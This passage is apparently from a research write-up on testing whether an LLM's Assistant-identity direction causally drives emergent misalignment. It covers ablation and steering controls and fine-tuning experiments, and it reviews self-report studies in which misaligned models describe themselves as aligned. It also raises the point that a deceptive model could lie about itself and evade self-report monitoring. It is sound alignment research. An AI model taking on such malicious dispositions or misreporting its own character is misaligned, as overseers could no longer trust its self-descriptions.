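Let r be the malice direction and q the Assistant direction, both of length one, and let c be their cosine. A share c² of the malice direction's squared length lies along q, so ablating q removes that share before the network has computed anything. The share is only 1% at a cosine of 0.1, which hardly matters, but it is 32% at 0.565, the overlap Nadaf measured between a recklessness subspace and the Assistant direction.

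In a particular answer, the loss also depends on how Assistant-like the activation x is. The malice score after the ablation is

r·x − c(q·x)

Suppose an answer has a malice score of 12 and an Assistant score of 18, and the cosine c between the two directions is 0.565. Setting the Assistant score to zero lowers the malice score by 0.565 × 18, or about 10.2, which leaves 1.8. The whole fall comes from subtracting a component that overlaps with the malice direction, but it makes malice appear to depend almost entirely on the Assistant. Setting the Assistant score to a role average of 9 instead would halve this fall to 5.1. If the cosine were −0.565, setting the Assistant score to zero would raise the malice score by 10.2, and the Assistant would appear to have been suppressing malice.

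### Orthogonalised directions and matched cosines

The simplest control is to subtract from q its component along r:

q⊥ = q − (q·r)r

Researchers then rescale q⊥ to length one and repeat the experiment with it. Because q⊥ is perpendicular to r, adding or ablating it does not change the malice score at that layer. If the malice in the model's answers still changes, the overlap at that layer cannot be the reason.

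*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Steering a model towards one behaviour had also produced a second, untargeted behaviour. The experimenters subtracted the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector at each layer and steered again. The second behaviour still appeared, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in three cases, so the overlap between the steering vector and that direction did not fully explain the link between the two behaviours.

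Subtracting at each layer matters because the malice direction can change from one layer to the next. A vector that is perpendicular to malice at layer 20 may have a component along the malice direction at layer 25, and much of the added vector will still be in the residual stream there. Researchers can compute the added vector's cosine with the malice direction at each later layer and subtract any large components too.

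An orthogonalised direction tests whether any effect survives without the overlap. To find out whether the overlap alone could have produced the original effect, researchers can construct random directions with the same cosine:

w = cr + √(1 − c²)u

Here u is a random unit vector perpendicular to r. The vector w also has unit length, and its cosine with r is exactly c. If steering along many directions like w raises malice as much as steering along the Assistant direction does, the increase can be explained without the identity.

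Danilov and colleagues' regression, which estimates passive movement along their identity axis, serves the same purpose. Later layers reshape the added vector, so the cosine at the layer of intervention does not determine how much passive movement to expect in those layers. For this reason, they fitted a separate line at each later layer, using 40 random features.

For malice, suppose random directions with cosines of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 raise the malice score at some later layer by 0.2, 1.4 and 2.6. The fitted line is 0.2 + 12 × cosine, which predicts a rise of 3.8 for an Assistant direction with a cosine of 0.3. If the actual rise is 9.0, the remaining 5.2 is the active part. If the random directions scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.3, the active part is 4 standard deviations, which would be hard to attribute to the overlap.

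Random directions in a large space mostly have cosines close to zero, so the regression's prediction for a cosine of 0.5 extrapolates far beyond the data. Constructing directions with the required cosine avoids this. The regression also corrects only for overlap with the measured axis. Danilov and colleagues studied a feature that makes characters describe themselves in AI-like terms, yet steering with it moved the model towards the role-played characters. They attribute this to the feature's cosine of 0.48 with another feature that promotes role-play. An Assistant direction could similarly change malice because it overlaps with a third direction, such as coldness, that affects malice.

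### Random directions, coherence and dose

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations changes its answers. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B-IT with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match real features. At layer 9, 72% of the random directions had a consistent visible effect, compared with 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. None of them made other characters behave like the Assistant, which is better evidence for the Assistant features than the fact that those features change the text.

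Random controls should change the activations by as much as the real intervention does. With steering, researchers can simply add both vectors at the same length. Ablation is easier to get wrong because ablating a random direction usually changes the activation much less. For example, an activation of length 100 in 5,120 dimensions has a typical projection onto a random direction of 100/√5,120, or about 1.4. Ablating that direction moves the activation by about 1.4, whereas ablating an Assistant direction with a projection of 18 moves it by 18. A norm-matched control also moves the activation by 18 by subtracting (x·q)u, where x is the activation, q is the unit Assistant direction and u is a random unit vector. Alternatively, researchers can draw the random direction from the part of the space where activations vary most, so that ablating it removes a similar amount.

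The answers must also stay coherent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) used the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above on a five-point scale, then tested the steered models on general knowledge and reasoning. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering along personality traits lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on one test and 6 points on the other. Losses of this size would not explain a fall in malice from 40% to 10%, but they could matter if malice had fallen by only a few points. Some average fluency scores in the final results were below 3.5, with a low of 3.1, so researchers should check coherence on the same answers they use to measure malice.

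Varying the dose helps separate a specific effect from damage. Nadaf added the main direction of the recklessness subspace to an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at three layers while the model answered questions. At a dose of 0.1, the added vector was 10% as long as a typical activation.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
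| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Misalignment rises steeply up to a dose of 0.30, while nearly every answer stays coherent. At 0.50 the misalignment rate drops to 5.4%, but only because the model can hardly write coherently. Of the few answers that are still coherent, 87% are misaligned. Testing only the highest dose would have suggested that the direction had little effect. Nadaf did not repeat the injection with the Assistant component removed, so the overlap may have contributed to these results.

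An overlap can also affect behaviour at some steering strengths but not others. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes models explain things by analogy and contains a component for the word "Imagine". At high strengths, the models often repeated that word over and over. Removing the component stopped the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1–5%. At ordinary strengths, the vector performed about equally well with or without the component. Researchers should therefore compare the original and orthogonalised directions over a range of strengths.

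### Preventing misalignment without the overlap

Nadaf's main experiment removed the recklessness subspace during fine-tuning. The subspace had up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and Nadaf saved it to disk before training any misaligned model, so the results could not influence how it was chosen. While the model trained on risky financial advice, Nadaf replaced the residual stream h at those layers, for every token, with

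h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the basis vectors of the subspace. The same operation stopped the training signal from passing back through the removed directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the model had learned without the subspace.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Answers showing the trained financial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
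| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Recklessness subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recklessness subspace orthogonalised against the Assistant | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The zero in the third row was ambiguous because, with an overlap of 0.565, the projection had also removed about a third of the Assistant direction. The model might have stayed harmless because the intervention had disrupted the Assistant. Projecting out the orthogonalised subspace left the Assistant direction unchanged, and the rate was still zero.

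Both rates are zero, so they cannot show whether the overlap contributed partially. The average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is a little more informative. It was 34.0 with no projection, about 93.4 with the full subspace removed and 92.4 with the orthogonalised one. The overlap made almost no difference, although both scores are close to the top of the scale, which could hide a larger effect. Removing only part of the subspace's component, so that some misalignment remained, would be a more sensitive test.

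Nadaf intervened on recklessness in both experiments and never on the Assistant identity, so the identity may still affect misalignment even though the prevention did not need the overlap. A test of coupling would orthogonalise the Assistant direction against the recklessness subspace and remove it during the same training. If misalignment then failed to form, and a norm-matched random control made no difference, the identity would be contributing something beyond the component it shares with recklessness.

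The overlap may also have had no effect on behaviour from the start. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The additions hardly changed the effect of steering, with an average standardised difference of 0.12 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Evidently, much of a steering vector can have little or no effect. If the component that recklessness shares with the Assistant is like this, removing it would change little or nothing, even if the identity strongly influences misalignment by other routes.

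The random control is also weaker than it looks, because Nadaf matched it to the recklessness subspace in rank but not in the share of the activations removed. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or 0.08%, while the recklessness subspace holds much more. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run a control that removed an equal share.

The loss of the trained behaviour is a more serious problem. Nadaf had required the financial behaviour to stay within 5 percentage points of its normal rate, but it fell by 90. Nadaf measured this behaviour with the same alignment score as the misalignment, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned pushes it towards zero, and the fall isn't independent evidence of damage. However, the projection may have removed either misalignment in particular or the ability to portray a bad character at all. An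 ordinary check for damage would miss the loss of that ability, and the model's coherence score rose from 86 to 96. Asking the model to write a villain's dialogue would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Nadaf didn't test this model that way.

### Ablation with another persona's direction as a control

Drake and Eberstadt used a more demanding control when they ablated a misalignment direction in a misaligned model, a Qwen2.5-32B they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They collected 800 answers in each condition. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% and left coherence about the same. Ablating a random direction left the rate at about 22%, and ablating a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce it either.

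The code direction came from the same kind of contrast as the medical direction, between misaligned and aligned answers, so it should contain much of the same generic content, such as an unpleasant tone. After whitening, these two directions also overlapped more than any other pair. Yet removing the content they share was not enough to reduce misalignment. Researchers studying coupling could use the same design by ablating directions for other characters, such as a teacher or a pirate. If ablating each of those reduced malice as much as ablating the Assistant direction did, the effect would not be specific to the Assistant.

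Drake and Eberstadt also took a misalignment direction from one checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining and had not learned the direction. Across three training runs, an average of 2.83% of the recipient's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a separate run with a larger sample, the rates were 3.55% for the misalignment direction, 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% for no intervention. A sentiment direction, which is meaningful but unrelated to misalignment, gave 0.38% in a smaller sample.

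The effect is small, but it cannot depend on quirks of the source model's fine-tuning, because the recipient had not been through that fine-tuning. An identity direction that changed malice in a separately trained model would be similarly hard to dismiss. The random direction's rate of 0.90% also shows that a comparison with no intervention would have exaggerated the effect.

### Compensation and re-formed directions

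Training can compensate for an intervention, sometimes by so much that the effect reverses. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model away from misalignment while it trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in all three training runs. In one run, the rate increased with steering strength, from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at a moderate strength and 51.2% at twice that strength. Steering in random directions gave rates of 15.5–19.4%, at or below the baseline.

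Steering away from the direction during training may have pushed the model to learn more of it. If fitting the bad medical advice requires a malice score of 6 and researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to produce a score of 10. When the subtraction stops, the score is 10. Projection does not create this pressure because it sets the component to zero however much of it the weights produce.

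This difference may be why Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment while steering away increased it. Drake and Eberstadt's own projection results are consistent with this. They ablated a misalignment direction while training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA. Misalignment appeared in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% after a matched random ablation. The model also kept most of its tendency to write insecure code, with a rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4%. However, the training data and model size changed along with the type of intervention. Drake and Eberstadt think the data matter most. In their view, removing a direction works when that direction is a convenient shortcut for learning the task, and can backfire when it is part of a solution spread over many directions.

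Steering during training is a poor way to measure coupling because the model may learn to compensate for the steering. If researchers steered a model away from the Assistant during harmful fine-tuning and found more malice afterwards, the Assistant direction might have been suppressing malice. But the model might also have compensated by learning a stronger Assistant direction, which then produced more malice. These explanations imply opposite signs of coupling. Measuring the Assistant score after training, with the steering off, would help distinguish them.

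Compensation can also hide a real effect. Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations, so the weights could not change along the recklessness subspace during training. Misalignment was 26.6% with this restriction and 26.7% without it. Projecting the subspace out of the activations did eliminate misalignment, so the weight-update test alone would have wrongly suggested that the subspace was irrelevant. Nadaf also cites an earlier attempt by Chen and colleagues to penalise a trait direction during training, which failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

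Editing the weights after training can be equally ineffective. In one experiment, Nadaf edited six weight matrices, two in each of three layers, so that they could no longer write to the recklessness subspace of the residual stream. When Nadaf extracted the recklessness directions again from the edited model, about 97% of their squared length still lay in that subspace. Other layers also write to the residual stream and can restore what the edit removed.

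Nadaf then injected recklessness into the edited and unedited models to see whether the edit had made misalignment harder to produce. Both shifted noticeably towards misaligned answers at the same dose, 0.15, and the edited model responded about 21% more strongly to each increase in dose. Injecting a random direction had almost no effect. The experiment measured log-probability margins, not written answers, but it is good evidence that the edit had not removed the disposition.

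Ablating a direction while the model runs can fail for similar reasons. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues ablated individual features they knew were connected to a behaviour, and the behaviour rarely changed. They point out that several features can carry the same information, and that a model can recover information lost at one token from other tokens. Nadaf found that ablating the recklessness subspace from an already misaligned model cut misaligned answers only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Some of the remaining misalignment may come from other directions, or the intervention may have been too weak.

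If ablating the Assistant direction leaves malice unchanged, researchers should check that the ablation removed the Assistant identity. They can extract the identity direction again with the ablation in place, and ask the model who it is. If the identity has re-formed, they can ablate it at more layers and tokens. When Drake and Eberstadt extended their ablation from one band of layers to all of them, misaligned answers fell further, from 9.8% to 3.1%. But the answers also became less coherent, so damage to the model probably caused some of the further drop.

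### When orthogonalising spoils a direction

An orthogonalised control may no longer represent the original concept. If q⊥ represents the Assistant poorly, finding no change in malice when steering along it is weak evidence about the Assistant.

Noise is part of the problem, because subtracting a shared component increases the proportion of error in what remains. If random error makes up 4% of the identity direction's squared length, subtracting a malice component with a cosine of 0.565 leaves 68% of the squared length and nearly all of the error, which is then about 6% of the remainder. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 for the concepts of coordination and power. With a cosine that large, only 24% of the squared length would remain, and about 16% of that would be error. The paper's method transforms the coordinates to make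 the steering vectors perpendicular instead of subtracting one from another. This may make steering more reliable, but it does not determine which concept the shared part belongs to.

Subtraction can also remove more than researchers intend. Bhandari and colleagues found that, in four models, three components accounted for 93–96% of the variance among the directions for five personality traits. In a space with so few dimensions, subtracting malice from the Assistant direction will probably remove some of the Assistant's warmth and conscientiousness too.

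Subtracting even a small part of a direction might change its effect, so a large remainder does not guarantee that the direction still works as before. Nadaf extracted a direction for a misaligned assistant and subtracted the directions the model uses to quote villains. The orthogonalised direction retained about 99% of the original. Ablating the original direction lowered the model's margin for misaligned answers by 0.42, while ablating the orthogonalised one lowered it by 0.23. Both effects are small, so the difference may be noise.

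The objection matters most if malice has become part of the Assistant, because the overlap may then be what researchers are looking for. In the earlier example of a corrupted Assistant, the identity direction was 5n + 3m, where n is pure Assistant identity and m is malice. Subtracting the malice component leaves 5n, the direction for a harmless Assistant. Steering along 5n might leave malice unchanged even though the model's actual Assistant is malicious.

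Researchers can answer the first part of the objection by testing whether the orthogonalised direction still has its original effect. The steering vectors in *Behavioral Couplings* still produced their intended behaviours after orthogonalisation, as did the analogy vector after its "Imagine" component was removed. An orthogonalised Assistant direction should still change the model's answer when someone asks for its name. If it doesn't, the experiment provides no evidence about coupling. Researchers could also extract the direction separately from two halves of the data, orthogonalise each version and compare the results to see how much of the remainder is noise.

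The concern about integration has no such remedy, but it affects only negative results. If an orthogonalised direction still controls the identity and also changes malice, while answers stay coherent and random directions of the same size have little effect, the identity influences malice through more than the overlap. If the direction controls the identity but leaves malice unchanged, either the identity does not influence malice or it does so through the component that researchers removed. To test that component, they can compare the original Assistant direction with random directions of equal cosine. If all of them change malice equally, the shared component is enough to explain the effect, and interventions along these directions cannot show whether that component is part of the Assistant's character or just a tone that it shares with malice.

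## Testing whether the model treats the trait as its own

Even if the Assistant direction has a specific causal effect on malice, the model may not treat the malice as its own. Researchers can test this by asking the model about itself, checking whether the malice persists when the Assistant takes on other roles, and altering the model's self-model (its representation of who it is and what it is like). They learn more from each test if they record the activations during it.

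### Asking a misaligned model about itself

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then realigned the models by training them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on the same scale. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in either of two languages, one standing for "harmful" and the other for "harmless".

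Self-ratings and harmfulness scores both rose with misalignment and fell with realignment, and their rank correlation across 15 models was 0.79. But realignment lowered the self-ratings more than the harmfulness scores. In the trivia models, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers, while a self-rating probably reflects typical behaviour.

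Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a larger discrepancy. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned AI |
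|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The security and legal models were about as harmful as the first three, so the amount of misalignment does not explain the difference. The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where the first group chose the misaligned AI 76–95% of the time and the second group 1–14%. Weckauff and colleagues call the two groups coherent-persona and inverted-persona models. "Inverted" is a little strong. Models in the second group rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, and a forced choice between two descriptions does not show this partial change.

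In a test of endorsement, each model was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The finance model chose 99% of its clearly harmful answers. The insecure-code model chose only 14% of its harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model that always picked the more harmful text would choose all its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones. The test therefore measures which kind of answer a model selects as typical of itself. This is useful for judging ownership, but it does not require the model to recognise its own writing. Testing recognition would require alternatives that are as harmful as the model's own answers.

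Weckauff and colleagues also extracted a direction for harmful behaviour and another for rating oneself as misaligned. The cosine between them was near zero in all six models, which they suggest could explain how a model's self-ratings can fail to match its behaviour. But it was near zero even in the models whose self-ratings did match their behaviour, so it can't explain the difference between the groups. The directions also came from different kinds of text, full answers for one and short ratings for the other, which may have lowered the cosine.

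Ablating the harmful-behaviour direction while the model rates itself would be more informative. If the model then rates itself as less misaligned, the self-report depends partly on the same representation as the behaviour. Researchers could also record the Assistant score during the self-report to see whether the model is speaking as its usual character when it calls itself misaligned.

### Two objections to self-reports

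One objection is that training can change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 dialogues in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but the two groups behaved about equally badly. Training an assistant to describe itself as harmless could likewise produce an inverted pattern without changing its character. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model capable of deception might also lie about itself. A single self-report is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should use several formats, including indirect ones that training is less likely to have covered.

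The other objection is that the model may only be describing a character. A malicious assistant would call itself malicious, so the model could give this answer without any access to its internal states. This objection matters less for claims about integration than for claims about introspection, because a character's description of itself is part of the evidence for integration. But researchers still need to distinguish the model's own character from one it is temporarily playing.

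A model that speaks as an assistant doesn't necessarily treat the trait as its own. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along a single feature for harmful jailbreak personas, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, and it called itself a "harmful assistant". The model might treat this assistant as itself or as a villain it is playing. One possible check is to tell both the fine-tuned model and an original model playing a malicious assistant to drop any role and answer as themselves. If only the fine-tuned model still claims to be malicious, the malice is probably part of its default character.

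### Following the trait into role-play

If malice is part of the Assistant, it may persist when the Assistant plays someone else, depending on how much of the Assistant remains active during role-play. Danilov and colleagues found that features for the Assistant's behavioural traits, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the role-played ones. Each of these features was active in at most 2.2% of story samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, features for traits and AI identity together were active on average in 74% of the Assistant's samples and 56% of the role-played ones, and were almost inactive in stories. Steering along most of the trait features changed the role-played characters but not the characters in stories.

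Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of Assistant features and adds its own content to them, but a story character lacks that core. The model writes both characters in its own turn, so the turn markers cannot explain the difference.

To test for malice, one could have a misaligned model answer the same questions in three settings: as itself, while playing an English teacher called Jane, and in a story where Jane answers them. Danilov and colleagues deliberately used different characters for role-play and stories, but using Jane in both would be better for this test. The table shows invented rates of malicious answers in three models.

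| Model | As itself | Playing Jane | Jane in a story | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 2% | Malice accompanies the Assistant's core |
| B | 30% | 29% | 28% | Malice affects whatever the model writes |
| C | 30% | 2% | 2% | Malice is limited to the default character |

Model A's result would be more convincing if the core features were also more active during Jane's malicious answers, and if suppressing those features made her harmless. Model C's result is harder to interpret, because an Assistant with real malice could still play a kind teacher well. Using roles with no expected moral character would reduce this problem.

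The core may change during harmful training, since features for the Assistant's identity become less active. Researchers should check that the core still appears in the misaligned model's role-play before using it to explain anything. The core may also be smaller in other kinds of role-play, since Danilov and colleagues studied only four roles, in short and mostly emotional exchanges.

### Strengthening and disrupting the self-model

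In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B "Who are you?" 100 times each. They counted the replies that named the right model or developer and grouped the replies by meaning. The original models' replies formed one or two groups. In most of the eight combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuning that misaligned the model also made its replies less accurate and much more varied.

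They also showed each model two summaries of a news article, one by the model and one by Claude, and asked which it had written. Accuracy fell to about chance (50%) in every case except Seed-OSS-36B trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still usually named itself correctly, but it too could no longer pick out its own summaries.

But self-recognition can depend on superficial cues. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*) found that Llama 3 8B used length to distinguish its writing from that of other models. When they trimmed the texts to equal length, the model mostly lost this ability, although it could still distinguish its writing from a human's. So if a misaligned model guesses at random on a self-recognition test, it may only have stopped using such a cue, without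 any deeper change in its self-model.

Tagade and colleagues next gave models self-recognition training on 2,000 pairs of summaries with the correct answers. In misaligned GPT-4.1, this cut average misalignment across four tests from 0.49 to almost the original level of 0.03. But training on general knowledge questions or on correct financial or medical advice worked equally well, and on Qwen self-recognition training was the least effective of the four. The reversal is therefore little evidence about the role of identity.

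Self-recognition training stood out more when it came before the harmful training. It was the only one of the four that never made the later misalignment substantially worse, and in most cases it protected best or nearly best. On Qwen, training on correct financial advice and training on correct medical advice each increased the misalignment from later training on risky financial advice.

By contrast, misalignment increased when Tagade and colleagues disrupted self-recognition by training Qwen and Seed on the same kind of pairs with random answers. This happened whether the training came before or after the harmful data. They take this as evidence that a weakened identity contributes to misalignment. But about half the random answers are wrong, and Vaugrante and colleagues produced misalignment with wrong trivia answers that had nothing to do with identity. A good control would be to train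 on random answers to a question unrelated to identity, such as which summary is longer. If that increased misalignment just as much, disrupted identity would not be needed to explain the effect.

Researchers could also use activation measures to check whether self-recognition training raises the Assistant score or makes it more consistent across answers. They could then ablate the Assistant direction to see whether the protection disappears.

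### New persona, unstable Assistant or persona collapse

Tagade and colleagues conclude that an emergently misaligned model has a destabilised aligned character, not a coherent misaligned one. The evidence from Su and colleagues favours a coherent character. When they trained models on an evil character's answers, the models showed the trait on subjects outside the training data and kept almost all of their general knowledge. However, training on such answers teaches a coherent persona directly, and models trained on plain incorrect advice in the same experiments showed almost no misalignment.

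Costa and Vicente propose a third account, persona collapse, in which the model becomes worse at representing characters and keeping them distinct. They had models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose an end of the rating scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

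Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original models playing toxic characters. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, while most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. If one of those characters had replaced the Assistant, the ratings would have been low.

The three accounts predict different results for the identity direction. In an invented example, the original model's answers to three questions have Assistant scores of 17, 18 and 19. If the model adopts a coherent new persona, the scores might become 11, 12 and 13. If its Assistant becomes unstable, they might become 4, 12 and 20. Both sets average 12, so researchers need to look at the spread as well as the mean. The scores of a model that switches between two stable characters would also be widely spread, but would form two clusters.

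Persona collapse affects other characters as well as the Assistant. Costa and Vicente measure it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the characters effectively use. If the variances of the characters' activations along perpendicular directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with a variance of 4 each have a ratio of 144/48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4. Moving every character by the same amount towards malice would not change the ratio, so a fall in the ratio must reflect a change in how the characters are arranged relative to each other.

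| Account | Assistant's identity scores | Other characters | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent new persona | Move together to a new level | Can stay as distinct as before | Consistently misaligned |
| Unstable Assistant | Spread out | Can stay as distinct as before | Vary from answer to answer |
| Persona collapse | Overlap more with other characters' scores | Vary along fewer dimensions | Less consistent in many roles |

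In Qwen3-235B, the participation ratio at the final layer was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of this drop were specific to the insecure data. Averaged over all 94 layers, the drop specific to that data was only about half a point. The evidence for collapse is therefore weak in the middle layers, where researchers usually extract identity directions.

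No single account fits all the evidence. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI almost every time, which is hard to explain if the Assistant has only become unstable. But Tagade and colleagues found varied identities in most of their misaligned models, including the same Qwen model trained on financial and medical advice. The two tests measure different things, so a model could give different names for itself but consistent answers about its values. Researchers should run both tests on the same model.

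The evidence also doesn't favour one common misaligned persona. Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with its three most effective features and got three kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, including a demand for worship and rigid rules about gender. Tagade and colleagues found that removing the system prompt that states the model's identity substantially reduced emergent misalignment. This complicates their own account, because if a weak identity were the whole problem, removing the prompt should have increased misalignment. They suggest that harmful training exploits a well-defined Assistant character, which would mean that the same character can both protect against misalignment and make the model vulnerable to it.

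### Combining self-report with ablation

The most direct test of ownership is to ablate the identity direction and see whether malicious behaviour and malicious self-attribution both decrease. Ackerman and Panickssery did something similar with authorship. They extracted a direction from cases where Llama 3 8B correctly judged whether it or a human had written a text, and subtracted components related to answering "A", "Yes" or "I". Projecting this direction out at layer 16 reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not it had written the text. The intervention had no effect on unrelated control tasks or on the base model.

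The direction that controls claims of authorship would need adjusting before anyone used it to study malice. It was most active on cheerful, conversational texts and least active on unpleasant or technical ones, so it probably already overlaps negatively with the malice direction. Researchers should orthogonalise it against the malice direction and check that it still controls claims of authorship.

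For the combined test, researchers would replace the component of a misaligned model's activations along the Assistant direction with the average for role-played characters. They would then measure how often the model gives malicious answers to ordinary questions, how it rates itself, which of the two AI descriptions it chooses, and whether it endorses its own harmful answers.

| Malicious behaviour | Malicious self-attribution | Likely explanation |
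|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Both depend on the Assistant identity |
| Falls | Unchanged | The identity supports the behaviour, but the self-report has another source |
| Unchanged | Falls | The model stops claiming malice that does not depend on this identity |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither depends on this direction, or the ablation missed the identity |

The explanation for a fall in self-attribution depends on its size. If the model chose the misaligned AI 98% of the time before the ablation and 50% afterwards, it may now be guessing because "you" no longer refers to any particular character. A fall to 5% would mean that it consistently describes an aligned character. If the model falls to 50% and its answers to neutral questions about itself, such as whether it tends to write in lists, also fall to chance, the ablation has damaged self-description in general.

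The ablation might also change what the model counts as harmful. To test for this, researchers can borrow a method from Weckauff and colleagues, who showed models their own answers and attributed them to another AI. If the ablation changes the model's ratings equally whether answers are labelled as its own or another AI's, it has altered the model's judgement of harm. A larger change for answers labelled as its own would be evidence about whether the model treats the trait as its own.

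This experiment also needs the earlier controls for overlap and general damage, and it should use several ablation strengths. It is more plausible that malicious behaviour and self-attribution both depend on the identity if they begin to fall at the same strength than if one falls only when the answers become incoherent. If both do depend on it, strengthening the Assistant identity should raise both.

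The models trained by Weckauff and colleagues would make a good first comparison. In the finance model, behaviour and self-attribution can both fall. The legal model already describes itself as aligned, so the informative measure is its behaviour. If weakening the Assistant makes the legal model less malicious, its malice depends on the Assistant identity despite that self-description, and monitoring based on self-report would miss the problem. If the model becomes more malicious instead, the Assistant is probably suppressing a competing character, and its description of itself as aligned may be accurate.
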